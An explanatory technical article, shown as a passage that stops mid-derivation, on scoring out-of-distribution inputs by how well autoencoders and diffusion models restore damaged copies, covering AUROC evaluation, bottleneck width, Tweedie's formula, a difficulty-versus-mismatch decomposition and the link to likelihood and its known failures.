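# Denoising and restoration error as an out-of-distribution score

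## What does it mean to score an input by how well a damaged copy is restored?

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether a new input comes from the same distribution as a machine-learning model's training data. One family of methods uses a model trained to repair damaged inputs. A tester damages a copy of the new input, runs it through the model, and measures how far the repaired copy is from the original. If the model was trained on only one kind of data, a large distance is evidence that the input is of another kind.

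Out-of-distribution detection is needed because a trained network returns an answer to any input of the right shape. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who feeds a chest X-ray to a brain-tumour detector by mistake. The detector will probably still return a prediction, but it will be meaningless. The output doesn't give much warning either, since networks tend to report high confidence outside their domain too (Kent, 2021, *DOODLER*).

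Data drawn from the training distribution are *familiar* ("in-distribution" in the literature), and data drawn from any other distribution are *unfamiliar* ("out-of-distribution", or OOD). Nobody can collect a fair sample of everything unfamiliar, so training a classifier on examples of both is not a reliable way to tell them apart. Kent notes that if the familiar data are photographs of dogs, the other class would have to include cats, fruit, supernovae and maps of Poland, and anything left out would be unfamiliar to the classifier too.

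Engineers at Siemens ran into this difficulty in practice in the mid-1990s. In *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues trained classifiers to sort readings of one motor's electric current into healthy running and three kinds of fault. The classifiers were right 92 to 100 per cent of the time on new readings from the same motor, but only 25 to 55 per cent of the time on readings from a second motor. The monitor would have to work on motors that had never failed, so the team stopped training on fault examples and modelled only healthy running.

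Someone building a restoration score usually has only unlabelled familiar data. From these data they must construct a score $s(x)$ that is higher when $x$ is more likely to have come from elsewhere.

### The recipe

1. **Corrupt.** Damage the input $x$ to get a corrupted copy $\tilde{x}$, for instance by adding random noise to every pixel or by blanking out part of the image with a mask.
2. **Restore.** Pass $\tilde{x}$ through a *restoration model*, a network trained on familiar data to return the clean original from a corrupted copy. A restoration model whose corruption is noise is a *denoiser*. Call its output $\hat{x}$.
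3. **Compare.** Compute a distance between the original $x$ and the restored copy $\hat{x}$.
4. **Repeat and average.** Do the same with fresh random damage and combine the distances into one number.
5. **Threshold.** Flag the input as unfamiliar if the number exceeds a limit fixed in advance.

The distance in the third step is the *restoration error*, which many papers call reconstruction error:

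$$E(x) = d(x, \hat{x}).$$

The most common choice for $d$ is the mean squared error, the average of $(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$ over all $n$ pixel values. A *perceptual distance* such as LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) instead compares the internal features that a network pretrained on another task computes for each image. This comparison matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do.

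A related quantity measures how much the repair achieved. The *improvement* is the distance from the original to the corrupted copy minus the distance from the original to the restored copy:

$$I(x) = d(x, \tilde{x}) - d(x, \hat{x}).$$

Suppose noise moves two images by 0.25 each, and the model restores them to distances of 0.05 and 0.15 from their originals. The improvements, meaning the reductions in distance, are 0.20 and 0.10. If we assume the model restores familiar inputs better, the second image looks less familiar. A detector could therefore flag inputs with high remaining error or inputs with low improvement.

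With added noise, it hardly matters whether the score is the restoration error or the improvement. Noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ moves every image by the same mean squared distance on average, $\sigma^2$, so the improvement is a constant minus the error, and both put the inputs in the same order. With a mask, the two scores can disagree. If half of a photograph of a black night sky is blanked out, the damaged copy is nearly identical to the original. The restoration error is tiny, which suggests a familiar input, but the improvement is also tiny because there was little to repair, and that suggests an unfamiliar one.

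The fourth step accounts for randomness in the damage and, in many models, in the repair. Because of this randomness, a single attempt can restore a familiar image badly or an unfamiliar one well. Liu and colleagues restore each image ten times and take the median distance, which worked better than the mean in their preliminary trials.

A restoration error of 0.05 means little unless we know what error familiar inputs usually get. The builder therefore keeps some familiar data out of training as a *calibration set* and scores it before setting a threshold. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) turns each distance between an input and its restored copy into a Z-score by subtracting the mean found on such held-out data and dividing by the standard deviation. This also makes it possible to average distances measured on different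 scales. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the calibration scores will then flag about one familiar input in twenty, but the builder can't tell from familiar data alone how many unfamiliar inputs it will miss.

Some detectors don't use a separate set of examples to choose their limits. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), which applies the score to agents that learn from a fixed log of past behaviour, sets its limits at a percentile of the errors on the training data. This is simpler, but networks usually restore their training examples better than new ones of the same kind. Limits based on training errors can therefore be too low, causing more false alarms than the percentile implies.

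### Measuring whether the score works

Researchers need unfamiliar data only to test the detector. They score batches of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and report the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one.

Three familiar images might have restoration errors of 1, 2 and 4, and three unfamiliar ones errors of 3, 5 and 6. Of the nine possible pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the unfamiliar image has the higher error in all but one, where its error is 3 and the familiar image's is 4. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. It would be 1 if every unfamiliar image had a higher error than every familiar one, and guessing gives 0.5.

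If the unfamiliar errors are instead 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the unfamiliar image has the higher error in only three of the nine pairs, and the AUROC is 0.33. This is an *inversion*: the unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower errors, so the detector does worse than chance. Flipping the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 0.67, but someone with only familiar data cannot know that a flip is needed, and it could make detection worse for a different kind of unfamiliar input.

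Four public image sets supply most of the test data:

- **CIFAR-10** has 60,000 small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplane, frog and truck.
- **CIFAR-100** has the same number of photographs at the same size, in a hundred other classes.
- **SVHN** (Street View House Numbers) has digits cropped from photographs of house fronts.
- **CelebA** has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, which experimenters often shrink to 32 by 32 pixels to match the rest.

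The main benchmark in *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) has twelve pairs, because each of the four datasets is used as the familiar set against the other three. Some pairs are much harder than others. *DUO* reports results for the detector of Graham and colleagues, which restores each image from many noise levels. Its AUROC is 0.992 when CelebA (faces) is the familiar set and SVHN (house numbers) is the unfamiliar one. It falls to 0.462, slightly worse than guessing, when CIFAR-100 is familiar and CIFAR-10 is unfamiliar. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are a *near-OOD* pair, meaning that the unfamiliar data closely resemble the familiar data.

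### The trouble with narrow layers

Scoring an input by how well a network reproduces it is older than the idea of damaging the input first. The early detectors used an *autoencoder*, a network trained to output its own input. Its encoder turns the input into a set of internal numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the input from them. If this set is much smaller than the input, the network cannot preserve everything and has to exploit regularities in the training data. *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification* (Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck, 1995) described a classifier based on the expectation that the network would accurately reproduce inputs of the kind it was trained on, but not others.

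The motor monitor from Siemens worked the same way. It reconstructed 319 measurements of the current's frequency spectrum from 20 internal units and used the squared error as its measure of abnormality. Petsche and colleagues chose 20 units by experimenting on the first motor. To avoid false alarms, the monitor reported a bad motor only if more than five of the last ten readings were more than five standard deviations above the training average. When the paper was written, the installed systems had recorded one real failure, a clogged filter on a water pump. During that failure, the daily average error jumped from under one standard deviation above normal to more than twenty.

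Choosing the layer's width is the weak point of this approach. Graham and colleagues explain that if the layer is too narrow, the network restores even familiar data badly, and if it is too wide, the network can copy anything, including unfamiliar data. They tried different sizes for several kinds of autoencoder and found none that suited every pair of image sets. One design, which stores typical patterns in a memory, had an AUROC of 0.569 with photographs of clothing as familiar data and handwritten digits as unfamiliar. A deeper version with a larger memory raised that to 0.915 but lowered the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 0.986 to 0.893.

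Medical images show a similar pattern. *MedIAnomaly* (2024) compared detectors on several sets of scans and found that a very small internal layer, of roughly 4 to 32 numbers, helped considerably where the abnormality filled only part of the image. The best size differed between sets and tended to be larger when the normal images were more varied. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (2024) reports that detection first improved and then got worse as the layer shrank from 128 numbers towards 1. Choosing the size from such detection results requires examples of the abnormalities, which the builder is supposed not to have.

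Even with a bottleneck of the right width, an autoencoder can perfectly restore inputs far from its training data. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, give an example that can be checked by hand. Suppose the training points all lie on the diagonal of a plane, at $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and so on up to $(5,5)$. A single internal number is enough to restore them if the encoder adds the two coordinates and the decoder outputs half the sum for each. The point $(3,3)$ becomes 6 and returns as $(3,3)$. The point $(3,1)$ becomes 4 and returns as $(2,2)$, so the detector flags it. But $(1000,1000)$ becomes 2000 and returns as $(1000,1000)$, with an error of zero, though it is far from the training data. Bouman and Heskes prove that purely linear autoencoders always have such points, arbitrarily far from the training data, and they find the same behaviour in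 experiments with ordinary non-linear networks.

It is less clear how often a wide autoencoder copies everything in practice. In the chest X-ray experiment of *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, widening the layer beyond 512 numbers did not reduce the error further, and abnormal images still had higher errors than normal ones. So total copying is a limiting case that real networks often don't reach. Even so, the error can be an unreliable score. When Graham and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and tested it against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.032, meaning a house number almost always had a lower error than a CIFAR-10 image. When they trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, it was 0.994.

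*Noise & pattern* (2025) blames the training objective. An autoencoder is trained only to copy its input faithfully, and narrowing the layer makes copying harder without changing that objective.

### Damage in place of a narrow layer

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) changed the objective in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*. They set a randomly chosen fraction of each training input's values to zero and trained the network, called a *denoising autoencoder*, to output the undamaged original. A network that copied its input would reproduce the blanks, and each one would add to its training error. To reduce this error, it must fill the blanks from the remaining values, using dependencies in the training data. Because such a network "cannot learn the identity", as Vincent and colleagues put it, its internal layer no longer has to be smaller than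 the input.

Denoising with autoencoders went back to 1987, as Vincent and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted good starting weights for deep classifiers and were not trying to detect novelty either. They damaged inputs only during training and gave the finished network clean ones. Whether to damage inputs at test time is a separate decision, and it matters for the score. When an unfamiliar input is intact, the network can use all of its information. If the tester damages the input first, some of that information is lost, and the network can replace it only with what it learned from familiar data. The recipe above damages the input at test time for that reason.

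An early comparison of denoising autoencoders with narrow-layer ones used household sounds. In *A Novel Approach for Automatic Acoustic Novelty Detection Using a Denoising Autoencoder*, Marchi, Vesperini and colleagues trained networks on 100 minutes of ordinary living-room noise (talk, television, meals) and tested them on about 70 minutes into which they had mixed 267 screams, alarms, falls and breakages. They measured success by the F-measure, which combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of events that were detected. The denoising autoencoder scored 93.4 per cent and the narrow-layer version of the same network 91.3. With a simpler network that processes the sound in one direction only, the scores were 92.4 and 89.1. Each score is for the best of several layouts, and the denoising version did modestly better with both networks.

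Kascenas, Pugeault and O'Neil (2022), in *Denoising Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI*, observe that autoencoders with a narrow layer tend to restore the healthy parts of a brain scan poorly along with the lesions. The error map then shows high error in healthy tissue too. To avoid this, they used denoising autoencoders trained on healthy scans.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

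A denoising autoencoder of this kind is usually trained with one amount of damage. A *diffusion model*, the type of network behind many image generators, can be understood for present purposes as a single denoiser trained at many noise levels. The *noise level* is the strength of the noise relative to the data, and diffusion papers index it by a timestep $t$. The noisy copy at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \alpha_t\, x + \beta_t\, \varepsilon,$$

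where $\varepsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, $\alpha_t$ is the share of the image that remains and $\beta_t$ is the strength of the noise. In the usual numbering $t$ runs from 0, the clean image, to about 1000, at which point practically nothing of the image is left. (Javid and colleagues number it the other way round, with clean data at $t = 1$.) Training picks an image, a timestep and some noise at random, shows the network $x_t$ and $t$, and penalises its squared error in predicting the noise. A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the image: multiply the predicted noise by $\beta_t$, subtract the result from $x_t$, and divide by $\alpha_t$.

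A trained diffusion model offers two ways to restore a noisy image. The first is a single pass: the network receives $x_t$ and its one prediction of the clean image is the restored copy. Since training minimises squared error, this prediction approximates the *Bayes denoiser*, which has the least mean squared error of all possible denoisers and returns the average of all clean inputs compatible with the noisy one, weighted by how probable each is:

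$$D(x_t, t) = \mathbb{E}[\,x \mid x_t\,].$$

At high noise levels many clean images are compatible with $x_t$, and their average is a blur.

The second way takes many steps. The model removes a little noise, then repeats this on the slightly cleaner image until no noise is left. Image generators work this way when they start from pure noise, but when they start from a partly noised photograph, what is left of the photograph steers the outcome. The result is sharp because the steps lead to one particular clean image instead of the average of many, though that image may not match the original photograph.

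A toy case shows how the error differs between one-step and many-step restoration. Suppose familiar data is a single number, $-1$ or $+1$ with equal chance, and the noise is strong enough to hide which. If the original is $+1$, one-step restoration returns the average, 0, so the squared error is always 1. Many-step restoration returns $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, so the squared error is 0 or 4, with an average of 2. The many-step error is higher on average, and it depends heavily on the draw, so repeated restorations matter more for many-step detectors, such as those of Graham and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, than for one-pass scores like the one Javid and colleagues analyse.

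## Why should a model restore familiar data better?

Training brings a denoiser close to the Bayes denoiser, the best one for familiar data. A detection score compares the trained denoiser's errors on different data, and it works only if the error is higher on unfamiliar data. Training doesn't guarantee this, because being the best denoiser for familiar data only means that no other denoiser does better on that data.

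Single numbers are enough to see what does decide it. Suppose the familiar data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written $N(0,1)$. The tester adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, also of variance 1, so the noisy copy is $x_t = x + \varepsilon$ (in the notation of diffusion models, $\alpha_t = \beta_t = 1$). Data and noise contribute equally to the spread of the noisy numbers, so the best guess at the original is half of the noisy number, and the Bayes denoiser is $D(x_t) = x_t/2$. The restored copy misses $x$ by $(x - \varepsilon)/2$. Averaged over the noise, the restoration error at $x$ is

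$$E(x) = \frac{x^2}{4} + \frac{1}{4}.$$

The constant term comes from noise that the denoiser leaves in. The other term arises because the denoiser halves the original number along with the noise. For familiar numbers, $x^2$ averages 1, so their average error is 0.5. Before denoising, the noise causes an average squared error of 1, so restoration halves the error.

At $x = 3$ the error is 2.5. The improvement is $1 - 2.5 = -1.5$, so the restored copy is farther from the original than the noisy copy was. Restoration increases the error when $x$ is more than about 1.73 from zero. Roughly 8 per cent of familiar numbers are that far out, so a negative improvement does not by itself mark an input as unfamiliar.

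### Where the correction points

A general rule lies behind the halving. Let $p_t$ be the density of noisy familiar data at noise level $t$. *Tweedie's formula* expresses the Bayes denoiser through the gradient of its logarithm:

$$D_p(x_t,t) = \frac{1}{\alpha_t}\left(x_t + \beta_t^2\,\nabla \log p_t(x_t)\right).$$

The gradient points in the direction in which the density of noisy familiar data rises fastest. The denoiser takes the noisy input, moves it that way by an amount that grows with the noise variance $\beta_t^2$, and rescales the result. (Diffusion papers call this gradient "the score", which has nothing to do with a detection score.)

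The derivation that Javid and colleagues give is short. The density $p_t$ at a point is an average, over all familiar inputs $x$, of Gaussian bumps centred at $\alpha_t x$. Taking the gradient multiplies each bump by $-(x_t - \alpha_t x)/\beta_t^2$. Dividing by $p_t$ turns the weighted average of $x$ into the average of the familiar inputs compatible with $x_t$, which is the Bayes denoiser by definition. This gives

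$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = -\frac{x_t - \alpha_t D_p(x_t,t)}{\beta_t^2},$$

and solving for $D_p$ gives Tweedie's formula. In the example, the noisy familiar numbers follow $N(0,2)$, the gradient is $-x_t/2$, and the formula returns $x_t - x_t/2 = x_t/2$, as before.

The formula uses the density of noisy familiar data, whatever the input's source, so a denoiser trained on faces corrects an image of a house number as if it were a noisy face. The denoiser pulls a noisy copy of an unfamiliar input towards the familiar data and away from the original input, which is the intuition behind using restoration error as a score. For example, the noisy copies of $x = 3$ centre on 3, and the denoiser moves them to around 1.5.

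But noisy familiar data can be dense in regions that contain no clean familiar data. In the earlier toy case, where the familiar numbers are $-1$ and $+1$, strong noise merges the two clusters into one hump centred on 0. The denoiser then restores the unfamiliar input 0 almost perfectly. Javid and colleagues extend this case to two parallel sheets of data.

### Difficulty and mismatch

Javid and colleagues split the average error gap between unfamiliar and familiar data into two terms. Here $p$ is the familiar distribution, $q$ is an unfamiliar one, and $D_p$ and $D_q$ are their Bayes denoisers. The tester has only $D_p$, and $D_q$ is used only in the analysis.

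Let $V_p(t)$ be the average squared error of $D_p$ on familiar data. It measures how much uncertainty about the original remains once the noisy copy is known. Let $V_q(t)$ be the same quantity for unfamiliar data under their own denoiser $D_q$. These are the intrinsic difficulties of the two kinds of data. (For images the theory adds up the squared errors of all pixels instead of averaging them, which changes every error by the same factor.)

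The error of the familiar denoiser on an unfamiliar input splits as

$$x - D_p(x_t) = \big[x - D_q(x_t)\big] + \big[D_q(x_t) - D_p(x_t)\big].$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus a cross term, and the cross term vanishes on average. To see why, hold the noisy copy $x_t$ fixed. The second bracket is then a constant. The first bracket averages to zero, because $D_q(x_t)$ is the mean of all unfamiliar inputs that could have produced $x_t$. So the average error on unfamiliar data is $V_q$ plus the mean squared distance between the two denoisers. Subtracting the familiar average $V_p$ leaves

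$$\Delta(t) = \underbrace{V_q(t) - V_p(t)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\|D_q(x_t) - D_p(x_t)\|^2}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

The argument needs very little. Reeves and Pfister (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Proofs for Diffusion Sampling*, use the same step to show that any denoiser's error is the minimum possible error plus its mean squared departure from the Bayes denoiser. Tweedie's formula turns the mismatch into a statement about densities:

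$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\|D_q - D_p\|^2 = \frac{\beta_t^4}{\alpha_t^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\|\nabla\log p_t(x_t) - \nabla\log q_t(x_t)\|^2.$$

The mismatch is never negative, and it is positive at any noise level between clean data and pure noise whenever the two distributions differ. If unfamiliar data were always as hard to denoise as familiar data, they would always have the higher average error, and the score would work on average. But unfamiliar data can be harder or easier to denoise, and when they are easier, the difference in difficulty counteracts the mismatch.

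Unfamiliar numbers drawn from $N(0, 0.25)$ have the same centre as the familiar ones and half the spread. The Bayes denoiser for the unfamiliar numbers would keep only a fifth of the noisy number, since data make up 0.25 of a total variance of 1.25, and its average error would be 0.2. The denoiser for the familiar numbers keeps half, so the two outputs differ by $0.3\,x_t$, which has a mean square of $0.09 \times 1.25 = 0.1125$. Its average error on the unfamiliar numbers is therefore $0.2 + 0.1125 = 0.3125$, which is lower than its error of 0.5 on the familiar ones, even though it is optimal for the familiar numbers.

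The same calculation applies to other kinds of unfamiliar data. The AUROC in the last column assumes that the tester averages each error over enough noise draws to remove its randomness.

| Unfamiliar data | Difficulty | Mismatch | Average error (familiar: 0.5) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exactly 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| $N(0, 0.25)$, narrower | 0.2 | 0.1125 | 0.3125 | 0.30 |
| $N(0, 4)$, wider | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.70 |
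| $N(3, 1)$, shifted | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 0.97 |

Shifted numbers are exactly as hard to denoise as familiar ones, so the whole gap in error comes from mismatch, and detection works well. A constant input poses no difficulty, and when it sits at the centre of the familiar data, no familiar input can have a lower error.

Changing the noise level does not help in this example. With noise of variance $s$, the gap for unfamiliar data from $N(0,v)$ is $(v-1)\,s^2/(1+s)^2$, which is negative for every $s$ if $v$ is below 1.

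With more than one dimension, unfamiliar data can differ from familiar data in direction as well as in spread. Suppose familiar points in a plane have variance 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, and the noise again has variance 1. The Bayes denoiser keeps 80 per cent of the horizontal coordinate and 20 per cent of the vertical one. If the unfamiliar data are the same cloud of points rotated by 90 degrees, the difficulty is still 1.0, but the familiar denoiser's error rises to 3.25 because it keeps the same percentages when they should now be swapped.

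Javid and colleagues prove the general version for centred Gaussian data. Rotating the familiar distribution never lowers the average error, but reducing its variance in some directions without increasing it in any always does. So restoration error responds strongly to variation in directions where familiar data hardly vary, and weakly to everything else. The house-number photographs in SVHN behave like the narrower distribution. In measurements on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they were easier to restore by more than enough to offset their mismatch with the training data.

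### From restoration error to likelihood

The decomposition concerns averages at one noise level. *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* (Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg, 2023) gives a stronger relation that holds for each input when all noise levels are taken together.

Let $\gamma = \alpha_t^2/\beta_t^2$ be the *signal-to-noise ratio*, which runs from 0 (pure noise) to infinity (clean data). Let $e(x,\gamma)$ be the restoration error of the Bayes denoiser at $x$, averaged over the noise. Let $p_G$ be the density of a standard Gaussian, and let $e_G(x,\gamma)$ be the error at the same $x$ of the denoiser that is optimal for standard Gaussian data. Then

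$$\log p(x) = \log p_G(x) + \frac12\int_0^\infty \big[e_G(x,\gamma) - e(x,\gamma)\big]\,d\gamma.$$

The log-probability of $x$ equals its log-probability under a Gaussian, plus half the total amount by which the familiar denoiser's error at $x$ is lower than the Gaussian denoiser's.

The proof compares the distribution of noisy copies of $x$ with the distribution of noisy copies of familiar data as a whole. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, is the average logarithm of the ratio of their densities. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. At $\gamma = 0$ everything is noise, so the divergence is zero. As $\gamma$ rises and the noise weakens, the copies of $x$ become easier to tell from copies of familiar data. Kong and colleagues prove that the divergence then grows at a rate of exactly $\tfrac12 e(x,\gamma)$,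 which sharpens a 2005 result by Guo, Shamai and Verdú for averages over all inputs.

The same holds for noisy Gaussian data, with $e_G$ in place of $e$. The difference between the two divergences starts at zero and tends to $\log\,[p(x)/p_G(x)]$ as the noise disappears, so integrating the rates gives the formula. The formula includes the Gaussian because, for continuous data, the total restoration error over all noise levels is usually infinite, but the difference between two such totals is finite.

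An equivalent form shows more plainly how restoration error enters. In $d$ dimensions,

$$-\log p(x) = \frac d2\log(2\pi e) + \frac12\int_0^\infty\Big[e(x,\gamma) - \frac{d}{1+\gamma}\Big]d\gamma.$$

In the one-number example, the error at any signal-to-noise ratio is $e(x,\gamma) = (x^2+\gamma)/(1+\gamma)^2$, which equals $x^2/4 + 1/4$ at $\gamma = 1$. The integrand becomes $(x^2-1)/(1+\gamma)^2$, and its integral is $x^2 - 1$. Half of this integral, plus the constant, is the negative logarithm of the standard normal density. This negative logarithm rises by 4.5 between $x = 0$ and $x = 3$, so the density at 3 is about 90 times lower than at 0.

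For data with discrete values, such as pixels stored as whole numbers, Kong and colleagues obtain a simpler result that doesn't involve the Gaussian: $-\log P(x)$ is half the area under the curve of restoration error against $\gamma$. If the familiar data are $-1$ and $+1$ with equal chance, the error at either value falls from 1 when the input is pure noise to 0 when there is no noise, and the area under the curve is $2\log 2$, or about 1.39.

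Summing the Bayes denoiser's squared errors with equal weight per unit of $\gamma$ therefore gives the negative log-likelihood, up to a constant. A detector that uses this sum as its score ranks inputs exactly as likelihood does.

The two terms of the error gap, mismatch and difficulty, also have exact counterparts when integrated over signal-to-noise ratios. The integrated mismatch corresponds to a KL divergence. Venkat and Weissman (2011), in *Pointwise Relations between Information and Estimation in Gaussian Noise*, state a relation due to Verdú that the KL divergence between the right and the wrong distribution equals half the integrated excess error of a denoiser built for the wrong one. The integrated difficulty corresponds to *entropy*, a measure of how spread out and unpredictable the data are.

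The numbers from $N(0,0.25)$ have an entropy 0.693 lower than that of the familiar data, and their divergence from the familiar distribution is 0.318. The sum is $-0.693 + 0.318 = -0.375$, so these unfamiliar numbers are on average more likely under the familiar density than the familiar ones are. They also had the lower restoration error at a single noise level.

*Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) gives a local form of Verdú's relation. As noise variance increases, the KL divergence between the two noisy distributions falls at a rate equal to half the mean squared difference between their log-density gradients. Apart from a scale factor, this rate is half the mismatch term at that noise level. A restoration test at one noise level therefore reflects how fast extra noise reduces the difference between familiar and unfamiliar data. In the example, with noise of variance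 1, the divergence is falling at a rate of 0.056 per unit of variance.

These identities hold on average over the noise, but single draws can be far off. Venkat and Weissman track the excess error along one noise path as the noise builds up, and compare it with the logarithm of the density ratio it should match. The difference has mean zero and a variance of twice the KL divergence. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.80, more than twice the divergence, so one noise path per input gives a very rough estimate.

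### The failure that comes with likelihood

The score's link to likelihood is not enough to justify it, even though flagging improbable inputs sounds reasonable, because likelihood had already failed as a detector on ordinary image sets.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs. Glow is a network that computes the exact density it assigns to an image. They scored test images in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, while images from SVHN, a set of house numbers, averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the average log density was about 3,300 bits higher for the house numbers than for the familiar kind of photograph. A model trained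 on pictures of clothing also assigned higher densities to unfamiliar images, averaging 2.958 for new clothing and 1.833 for handwritten digits.

The whole distribution of SVHN values lay on the more likely side, so outliers did not cause the result. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference. The failure occurred in only one direction, since a model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN. The most likely inputs were images of a single colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension, similar to the constant input in the table above.

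Nalisnick and colleagues explain this with an approximation around the average image. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less in every colour channel. They say SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, much as $N(0,0.25)$ sits inside $N(0,1)$. To test this, they moved pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance, and the likelihood of both image sets went up. They derived the result only for a restricted version of Glow and call the approximation crude, so it is suggestive rather than conclusive for other models.

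A more general explanation comes from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*. For any model $p$ and any data distribution $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - H(q),$$

where $H$ is entropy. Unfamiliar data pay for their divergence from the model but gain if their own entropy is low. This is the same trade as between mismatch and difficulty, and it can go wrong even when the model is perfect. If the average gap is also large compared with the spread of individual values, most individual comparisons come out inverted as well. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropies of the image sets, since entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They rely on the reasonable assumption that varied photographs have more of it than house numbers. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026)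 builds on the same view and derives a lower bound on the likelihood advantage of familiar data that rises with the entropy of the unfamiliar data.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem raise a serious objection to their own entropy account. A photograph of a house number would never occur as a CIFAR-10 image. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 should therefore give house numbers a density of zero, which would make the KL divergence infinite, and no entropy advantage could offset that. Real models give house numbers a high density, so model errors must contribute to the failure. For image data, then, entropy probably explains the direction of the failure, and imperfect fitting explains why the divergence is too small to prevent it.

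### Other weights, other distances

Most restoration scores are not likelihoods, because they weight the noise levels differently from a likelihood. The weights that give a likelihood depend on whether the error is measured in the image or in the noise. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, write the same relation for a network that predicts the noise instead of the image. The squared error in the noise is $\gamma$ times the squared error in the image, so equal weight per unit of $\gamma$ becomes equal weight per unit of $\log\gamma$. A detector that averages image errors over evenly spaced timesteps generally uses neither weighting. The same is true of a detector that, like that of Graham and colleagues, first divides the errors at each noise level by their standard deviation on familiar data.

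In two dimensions the weights can change the ranking, unlike in the one-number example, where the error rises with the distance from zero at every noise level. In the familiar cloud with variance 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, a point 1 unit above the centre is less likely than a point 3 units to the right of it, because familiar data vary much less vertically. At $\gamma = 1$ the less likely point also has the larger restoration error, 1.32 compared with 1.04. At $\gamma = 0.01$ the noise hides the shape of the cloud and the denoiser returns something close to the centre for any input, so the error is 1.14 for the point above and 8.47 for the point to the right. A score that puts most of its weight on strong noise therefore reverses the order. Which ranking detects unfamiliar data better depends on where those data lie.

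The connection between restoration error and log-probability also depends on using squared error. The average of the compatible clean images is the best guess under squared error, but generally not under a perceptual distance such as LPIPS. The decomposition into difficulty and mismatch relies on that average, so neither it nor the formula for the log-probability carries over.

In the benchmark of Javid and colleagues, a diffusion model's negative log-likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.584 over the twelve pairs of image sets, while the detector of Graham and colleagues averaged 0.817. With CIFAR-10 as familiar and SVHN as unfamiliar, the figures were 0.545 and 0.944. The diffusion likelihood was close to guessing on that pair, a milder failure than Glow's. The two detectors differ in weights, distance and number of restoration steps, so the comparison does not isolate the cause, but it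 shows that a restoration score can succeed where likelihood fails. On the near-OOD pair where the detector of Graham and colleagues fell just below guessing, likelihood did hardly better, at 0.480.

### What a trained network adds

The results so far assume Gaussian noise, squared error and an optimal denoiser. The noise assumption is the easiest to relax. In *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models*, Aharoni and Pfister (2026) prove a counterpart for discrete data that covers any noise acting on each variable independently, including random masking and random substitution. A different quantity then replaces squared error in the sum. For masking, it is based on the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden value. The result does not cover masking one connected block of an image, because the pixels are then not masked independently.

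In Aharoni and Pfister's result, the total is the same for every admissible kind of noise if the probabilities are exact. When they used trained networks of limited size, they found large differences in the total between kinds of noise on synthetic sequences, text and CIFAR-10. Their identities also assume that a network's outputs at all noise levels belong to one consistent probability distribution. Ordinary training does not enforce this, so they treat the total as a stand-in for the likelihood.

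The assumption of an optimal denoiser matters most for detection. On familiar data, every departure from the Bayes denoiser adds to the average error. In *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, Kong and colleagues used two published diffusion models to estimate the negative log-likelihood of new CIFAR-10 images, and obtained $-3.56$ bits per dimension from one and $-4.09$ from the other. (Densities can exceed 1, so negative values are possible.) Apart from errors in the numerical integration, such an estimate can only be too high on average, so the lower one is closer to the truth. The difference between the two networks on the same familiar images, about half a bit per dimension, is half the gap between Glow's scores for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. More training on the denoising error lowered the estimates to $-3.84$ and $-4.28$, mostly by reducing errors at weak noise. Kong and colleagues also found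 that at some noise levels, published networks did worse than the best linear denoiser, which uses only the mean and covariance of the data.

On unfamiliar data, a departure from the Bayes denoiser can lower the error. If $f$ is the trained network, the argument behind the decomposition gives its average error on unfamiliar data as

$$V_q(t) + \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\|D_q(x_t) - f(x_t)\|^2.$$

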